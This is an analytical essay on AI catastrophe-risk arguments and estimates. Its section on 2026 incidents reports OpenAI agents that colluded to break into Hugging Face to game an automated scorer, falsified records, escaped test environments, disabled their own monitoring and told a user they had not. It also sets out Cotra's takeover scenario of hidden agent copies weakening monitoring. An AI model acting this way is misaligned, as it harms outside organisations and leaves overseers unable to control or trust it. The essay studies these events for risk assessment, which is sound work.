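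An AI disaster could be sudden and easy to trace, like a reactor accident, and Carlsmith himself listed this as a difference from climate change. But people would lose a lot by giving up AI, as they would with fossil fuels, especially if their rivals kept using it. The climate comparison therefore understates how likely people are to notice and react, though it may be about right on whether they would stop using AI. It also fits Christiano's story about measurement better than his story about a sudden breakdown, because in the measurement story the harm builds up slowly and nobody can agree on its cause.

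### The attack of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the agents' full abilities, but had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Many of them began working together anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

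A mistake in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks. They wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Some also falsified records of their actions, though as far as the investigators could tell, they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people.

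The agents were trying to get a passing mark, not to gain power for its own sake, but they still broke out of a contained environment, got unauthorised access and tried to manipulate the process that judged them. Those actions cover three of Carlsmith's four examples of a warning shot. Carlsmith had also foreseen that this could happen with agents nobody had released to customers, and used the term "unintentional deployment" for a system that escapes from training or testing and gains influence in the outside world.

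Smaller failures came first, as Garfinkel had predicted. According to the contents list of OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents were already communicating in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they compromised an internal system and caused an outage. OpenAI had about two months after the first sign but didn't prevent the attack. This is consistent with Garfinkel's claim that people would notice problems well before a catastrophe, since the attack was not a catastrophe. But it shows that an early sign can be easy to see in hindsight and still not lead to an adequate response.

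Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much private information for a report it published in May 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped from test environments or gave themselves more access than they were allowed, and some tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic also reported agents that had escaped to cheat on tasks. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays an article in *Fortune*, says that by October there had been more than a hundred incidents in which agents from leading laboratories attacked outside organisations, including US government websites.

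### Two pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In September another research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. At the end of the month it said it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security problems.

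During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded, using flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

More failures followed almost at once. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team on 3 October while working on a repair. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed part of its monitoring and then told the user it hadn't. Both agents had treated ordinary coding instructions as permission. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

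On 22 October METR and Redwood disclosed further weaknesses, which they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

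Governments had been slower. In June, before the attack, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* described Congress as having done so little about AI that the White House held all the power. One congressman was preparing a bill to require testing of the most advanced models.

### What the year's events support

People who expect failures to be corrected in time can point out that OpenAI twice stopped some of its most valuable work and gave up a release while competing with other companies. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always overrides caution. OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate, and its technical report says that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

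Outsiders also soon found a likely cause. Financiarul reports that the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors examined how OpenAI scored the test and found that an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. If it had even a small chance of cheating successfully, it had nothing to lose by trying. Developers can easily change that rule, but penalising every attempt they catch could turn out to be another patch.

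The sequence of events supports the other side more than any single incident does. Agents communicated in unexpected ways in May, caused an outage and then attacked Hugging Face in July, reached the internet again in September and switched off monitoring in October. OpenAI repaired particular weaknesses, and eleven days was long enough for that, but not for finding out why its agents kept doing such things. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first saw the July attack mainly as a security problem and only later traced it to misaligned ways of solving hard tasks. So far this looks a lot like patching. But a few months is a short time to judge by, and part of the increase in known incidents must come from people looking harder for them.

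The investigation of the July attack also depended on AI. There were far too many records for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but he expected that to change. If it does, people may no longer be able to learn from warning shots.

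None of these events comes close to meeting Carlsmith's fourth premise, which requires more than $1 trillion of damage. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, the head of Hugging Face, Clément Delangue, called for a response that included $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defences, which is a ten-thousandth of that threshold. If a hundred affected organisations had each lost $10 million, which is probably far too high, the total would be $1 billion, or a thousandth of the threshold.

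Delangue said in November that he considered the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero". Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) comments that this is a personal judgement, and that measuring failures like the one in July doesn't produce a rate for future catastrophes. For the same reason, the attack doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about the earlier steps of the argument, because it shows that capable agents with a badly designed goal may break out and gain access nobody gave them, and that a leading company may miss the early signs.

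### Less time between warnings

Carlsmith thought correction was most likely to fail if AI progress became very rapid, for example because AI systems did more and more of the research. Corrections would then lag further behind the systems they were meant to address. Suppose a law takes two years to pass. If AI ability doubles every year, the systems it applies to will be four times as capable as those that prompted it, but if ability doubles every four months, they will be 64 times as capable.

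Rapid progress also makes a lead of a given length matter more. A developer three months ahead of its rivals has a system about 1.2 times as capable as theirs if ability doubles every year, and about 1.7 times if it doubles every four months. The same applies to a misaligned system that is ahead of the systems people would use to stop it. Part of the classic argument therefore holds without a sudden jump in ability, because people could get several tries at correcting failures and still run out of time.

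Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators and the forecaster whose work Carlsmith had used, thinks there may be very little time to correct failures. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026) compares the attack with the known cases from six months earlier, in which single agents edited the tests they had to pass or looked up answers. She writes that, starting from those cases, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. They might then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models, while the company hands over more of its work to them and governments come to depend on its systems.

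Cotra's 50% is an impression, and every later step in her story gives people another chance to intervene. Her point about warnings is more persuasive. The July agents left a lot of evidence because they were trying to fool an automated scorer. Agents trying to fool human investigators could have left much less, so she isn't sure people will get such a clear warning again before it is too late.

Faster AI research could speed up repairs as well. OpenAI's agents found holes in its defences during an 11-day pause, and Anthropic's automated researchers reduced known faults in its models more than its human researchers had. Nothing comparable would speed up the political response. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post, says its writer had been counting on society to respond over five or ten years. After the attack, the writer still thought that politicians and the public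 might well respond, but took much more seriously the possibility that they had between six months and two years to do so.

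## Do the rebuilt arguments give similar estimates of the risk?

The estimates differ widely. Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 ran from one in five million to more than 77%. Other published estimates are also far apart, partly because people were estimating different things.

The table gives estimates from individuals and two groups. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed people who work on the long-term risks of AI. In 2023 a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-term questions, assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises.

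| Who and when | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next 100 years | None | About 10% |
| Garfinkel, 2020 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | Next 100 years | None | 0.1% to 1% |
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None | About 5% |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | The same | By 2070 | None | Above 10% |
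| Shah, December 2021 | Catastrophe by way of Carlsmith's premises | By 2070 | None | 3%, then about 4% |
| Turner, 2022 | Unaligned AI wipes out humanity | Within 50 years | None stated | About 70% |
| Bensinger's respondents, May 2021 | The future is drastically less valuable than it could have been, because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | No limit | None | Median 30% |
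| Superforecasters, May 2023 | All six of Carlsmith's premises are true | By 2070 | None | 1% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI | By 2200 | AGI exists by 2070 | 6% |

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* give no overall probability of catastrophe, so readers can't directly compare the rebuilt estimates with classic ones. The closest figure from the classic side is more than 77%, from Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. Russell's *Human Compatible* and Ngo's case from first principles also give no overall probability.

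Christiano's guess that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse is an expected loss, so it doesn't belong in the table. A 15% chance of losing everything makes the future 15% worse, and so does a 30% chance of losing half.

Shah chose his numbers for the premises before looking at Carlsmith's. In the Alignment Newsletter (2021) he reported 3%, then said he had probably set his number for the fourth premise too low and would now say about 4%. He was a little more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but he called the difference tiny compared with how uncertain they both were.

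### Why Carlsmith's own number moved

Carlsmith tested low and high values for his premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He remarked that one might find the variation towards higher risk especially worrying. One reason is that high values pull up the average. Someone who gives equal weight to 1%, 5% and 40% should put the risk at about 15%, although the middle value is 5%.

Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in a note that gives no reason for the change. Shorter timelines alone probably do not explain it, since even certainty about the first premise would have raised the total only to 7.9%.

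A 2023 essay by Carlsmith may explain some of the change. He had taken the arguments seriously for years but still felt, at a gut level, that the world would stay normal. He used to treat that feeling as a reason to doubt the arguments, but he came to trust it less. When he first used one of the new language models, his gut reaction was surprise, even though he had explicitly expected such models to improve fast. He decided that people who can predict better AI should already be about as worried as they expect to be when they see it.

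His essay includes a rule for anyone whose estimate keeps rising. A consistent person's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If they now say 5%, they can't think they are more than 50% likely to ever say 10%, or more than 25% likely to ever say 20%. One doubling in thirteen months is therefore not a sign of bad reasoning, but several in a row would suggest that the earlier estimates were too low.

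Carlsmith also explained how a reasonable person could expect to become more worried for a while. On his 2021 numbers, there was a 65% chance that APS systems would become possible by 2070, which would raise his estimate to 7.9%, and a 35% chance that they would not, which would lower it to zero. The average is still 5.1%, but the estimate could rise before 2070 and would fall to zero only when 2070 arrived without APS systems.

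### Why the figures are hard to compare

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe from power-seeking if people ever learn to build APS systems. They think there is a 50% chance that people will learn to build them by 2070 and a 90% chance that they eventually will, and that any catastrophe would follow quickly. They could truthfully report a risk of 5% by 2070, 9% with no time limit, or 10% if people learn to build APS systems. If they also feared that people would misuse AI, their estimate of total AI risk would be higher.

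Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's original 5% may be closer than they look, because Ord's figure covers about fifty more years and includes misaligned AI that causes a catastrophe without seeking power. Garfinkel's figure covers the same century as Ord's and every kind of catastrophe that AI might cause, so definitions can't explain why it is ten to a hundred times lower.

Even people who answer the same question may understand it differently. One of Bensinger's respondents gave a 50% chance that AI systems would fail to do what people intended and that this would make the future drastically worse. That included futures in which people never develop advanced AI and so miss out on its benefits. On a narrower reading, the respondent would have said about 15%. Another gave 56% but would have said 38% if the question was meant literally, because people who deploy AI may have bad intentions, in which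 case a system that disobeyed them could be an improvement.

### Twelve reviewers and six premises

The reviews of Carlsmith's report are easier to compare, because most of the reviewers gave probabilities for the same premises and the same date. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects them with a table of the probabilities, and Carlsmith added two more reviews over the following two years. The reviewers included philosophers, AI safety researchers, an anonymous software engineer and an anonymous academic computer scientist. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

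| Reviewer | 1. APS systems possible | 2. Strong incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Humans disempowered | 6. Existential catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
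| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
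| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | >77% |

Soares used fewer steps. He gave 95% to something like the third premise and another 95% to catastrophe if it was true. With the remaining factor of 85%, these multiply to about 77%. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to only 44%, but he gave 65% overall and worried about the multiple stage fallacy.

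The twelve overall figures have a median of a little under 3% and a mean of about 17%. The estimates from Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland account for most of the mean. Neither number summarizes expert opinion well, because the reviewers weren't a random sample.

People with similar totals can also disagree widely about the steps behind them. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both estimated the risk at 2%. Wallace thought it unlikely that people would be able to build APS systems by 2070, but his remaining numbers give about a 17% chance of catastrophe if they can. The engineer was 90% sure that people would be able to build them, but gave remaining numbers that imply only a 2.5% chance of catastrophe in that case. If APS systems became possible, Wallace's estimate of the risk should therefore be about seven times the engineer's.

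The engineer's low figure comes mainly from the fourth premise. They expected warnings and feedback to prevent really damaging failures, and thought the comparison with climate change was misleading because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. Aschenbrenner's low figure comes partly from the sixth premise. He thought systems that people failed to correct would probably have values only subtly different from ours, and perhaps better ones.

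### What the superforecasters thought

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked its superforecasters to read Carlsmith's report, write reviews and fill in nearly the same survey as the other reviewers. Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise. These are their combined figures:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
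| 3. Alignment hard | 40% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humans disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Multiplying the first three figures gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith, so they gave twice his probability that people would face the dangerous situation these premises describe. But they were far more confident that people would get through it. They differed from him most on the fifth premise, where his figure is eight times theirs.

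The superforecasters put the probability that all six premises were true at 1%, but their figures for the individual premises multiply to 0.2%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because combining forecasts premise by premise loses the information that the same people are pessimistic about several premises. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to each of two premises and another gives 20% to each. Their products are 64% and 4%, which average 34%. Averaging the forecasts for each premise first gives 50% for both, and a product of 25%.

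In separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 2.4% from AGI that arrives by 2070.

Carlsmith moved only a little toward the superforecasters' estimate. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust them on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He also said he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. These are fair reasons not to adopt their number, but their optimism about correction remains a serious challenge to his fourth and fifth premises, especially as they were more pessimistic than he was about alignment.

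### Surveys of larger groups

Bensinger sent his survey to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. Besides the question about AI systems that don't do what people intended, he asked how likely it was that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically less valuable, and the median answer was 20%. Answers to the two questions ranged from about 2% to 98%.

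The survey's estimates are higher than most individual estimates from the same few organisations. One reader who kept a list of about fifteen published estimates was surprised that the survey's results would rank about fourth highest. Another suggested that people give lower numbers in public for fear of seeming strange, and admitted doing this unintentionally in conversation. More worried people may also have been more likely to reply to the survey. Either effect could be large enough to matter, and the survey can't separate them.

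Earlier surveys included people who do not work on AI safety. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Those in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of existential catastrophe at around 20%, and technical AI researchers at around 7%. In a survey by Grace and colleagues in 2016 and 2017, the estimate for an extremely catastrophic outcome was 5%.

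Specialists and general forecasters have continued to disagree even after debating each other directly. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked both groups to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade one another. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the participants agreed significantly more about AI in the near future than about the risks from it. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had kept their estimates low because they took Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar estimate, both mentioned in the background material, as the extreme view and didn't want to go higher.

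In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics to find out why they disagreed about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. This suggests that general forecasting skill goes with lower estimates, though it isn't clear whether that is because good forecasters aren't misled by dramatic stories or because they are used to questions that resolve within a year or two.

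All these surveys came before the incidents of 2026. Individual opinions have not obviously converged since then. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while LeCun considered it effectively zero. Delangue still thought it was close to zero after AI agents had attacked his own company.

### Does dropping the jump lower the number?

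A sudden jump in AI ability would leave people little time to correct failures, so it bears most directly on Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises. As an illustration, suppose someone who expects a sudden takeoff gave both premises 90% and kept Carlsmith's other numbers. The result would be 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 16%, roughly three times his estimate of 5%.

The same change has very different effects on other people's estimates. The middle column below is the product of the probabilities each person gave to the premises, so Kokotajlo's entry is lower than his overall estimate. Wallace gave no figure for the sixth premise, so it counts as certain here.

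| Whose numbers | Premises as given | Premises 4 and 5 both at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 14% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| Wallace | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Anonymous engineer | 2.3% | 20% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 14% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 16% |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 18% |
| Levinstein | 11% | 23% |
| Lifland | 30% | 34% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 41% |

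The superforecasters' figure rises about 65-fold because their low estimate depends almost entirely on people coping with failures. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's figures hardly change, since both forecasters already expected people to cope badly. Dropping the assumption of an intelligence explosion should therefore change the estimate much more for people who trust society to correct gradual problems than for people who don't.

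Excluding Thorstad, the highest product among the reviewers in this table is about 110 times the lowest, using their own numbers. If they all gave 90% to the fourth and fifth premises, the highest would still be about 20 times the lowest, mostly because they disagree about timing and how hard alignment is. That remaining gap is much larger than the effect of the same change on Carlsmith's estimate, which is threefold.

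The test is rough, partly because a jump would also leave less time for trial and error in alignment, which might raise the probability of the third premise. If someone who expects a jump gave that premise 70% as well, Carlsmith's total would be 28%. The reviewers' estimates also already reflect their opinions about takeoff. Aschenbrenner thought correction would be relatively easy unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. Soares saw a possible disagreement with Carlsmith about whether takeoff would be sudden.

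Soares also doubted that there would be a period in which AI systems could do trillions of dollars of damage but couldn't wipe out humanity, because he thought the range of ability between those points was too narrow. If he is right, nearly every disaster that meets the fourth premise will go on to meet the fifth, even if AI ability rises smoothly.

Few people are certain about takeoff either way, which reduces the effect of changing one's mind. If the risk is 16% with a jump and 5% without one, someone who gives the jump a 50% chance should put the total risk at 10.5%, and someone who gives it a 10% chance should put it at 6.1%. Moving from the first view to the second would reduce the estimate by about two fifths.

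Garfinkel's estimate fell much further. He had said in his interview that it dropped by an order of magnitude when he came to doubt the classic argument, and a reader inferred that it had started at 1% to 10%. The reader proposed a rule of thumb that people who accept the classic argument should put the risk at about 10%, and people who reject it but still expect AI to become very powerful should put it at about 1%. Garfinkel found these numbers reasonable, but noted that they were roughly his own. He thought the classic argument, if fully accepted, might support a figure well above 10%, and he believed Ord's 10% came from weighing several views.

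A tenfold fall in someone's estimate makes sense only if they had thought nearly all the risk came from the classic argument. Besides doubting the jump, Garfinkel questioned the argument's account of how machines get their goals, and in his review he gave the premise that alignment is hard a probability of only 15%. His case shows that giving up the whole classic argument can greatly lower an estimate of the risk, but it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the jump.

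### Did the conclusion stay fixed while the arguments changed?

Ngo's 2019 warning about motivated reasoning also applies to these estimates. If researchers once thought catastrophe likely because they expected a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and still think it likely after dropping that assumption, a sceptic may suspect that no counterargument would have changed their minds.

Carlsmith answered that his reasons had changed less than the sceptic supposes. He said that for him and others he knew, the basic idea had always been that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and might have reasons to disempower people if their objectives were faulty, with or without a sudden takeoff. This is a good defence of anyone who held that view all along, but not of people who said at the time that a sudden takeoff was what worried them.

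Another reply is that several independent arguments can support one conclusion. Suppose three unrelated routes to catastrophe each have a 5% chance. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If somebody shows that one route is impossible, the other two still support the conclusion, but the estimate should fall to just under 10%. It should rise again only if somebody finds a route that the original 14% did not include.

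The arguments about AI aren't fully independent, either. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* found researchers divided between very different scenarios, but the ones involving misaligned AI all depend on alignment being hard. Evidence that alignment is easier than expected would weaken the arguments for all of those scenarios, regardless of its effect on the risk of misuse or war.

The surveys give only weak evidence that estimates of the risk fell, because nobody asked the same people in both 2017 and 2021. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would see more than a 10% chance that the field would leave some technical safety problem unsolved, with a permanent and drastic loss to the future. When he asked a similar question in 2021, 11 of 19 people from those organisations (58%) gave more than 10%. He thought the lower figure partly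 reflected changes in the field, but that his prediction might also have been wrong to begin with.

It is also hard to tell from such surveys whether anyone changed their mind. One of Garfinkel's readers suggested that new people with a background in machine learning had brought new arguments. Shah replied that he and others had come from different fields, and had chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. People who found none of the arguments convincing probably went into other work, so a survey of safety researchers would tend to give high estimates of the risk even if few people who considered the arguments were persuaded.

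The suspicion is stronger about the size of the risk than about the case for working on it. Garfinkel cut his estimate tenfold and still thought that 0.1% to 1% was more than enough to justify "a lot of work and concern". One of his readers was considering writing a defence of the sudden jump, but doubted that even tripling everyone's confidence in it would change what most of them should do. If a 1% risk of losing everything already justifies a large effort, people in the field can honestly revise their estimates by a large amount and keep the same priorities.
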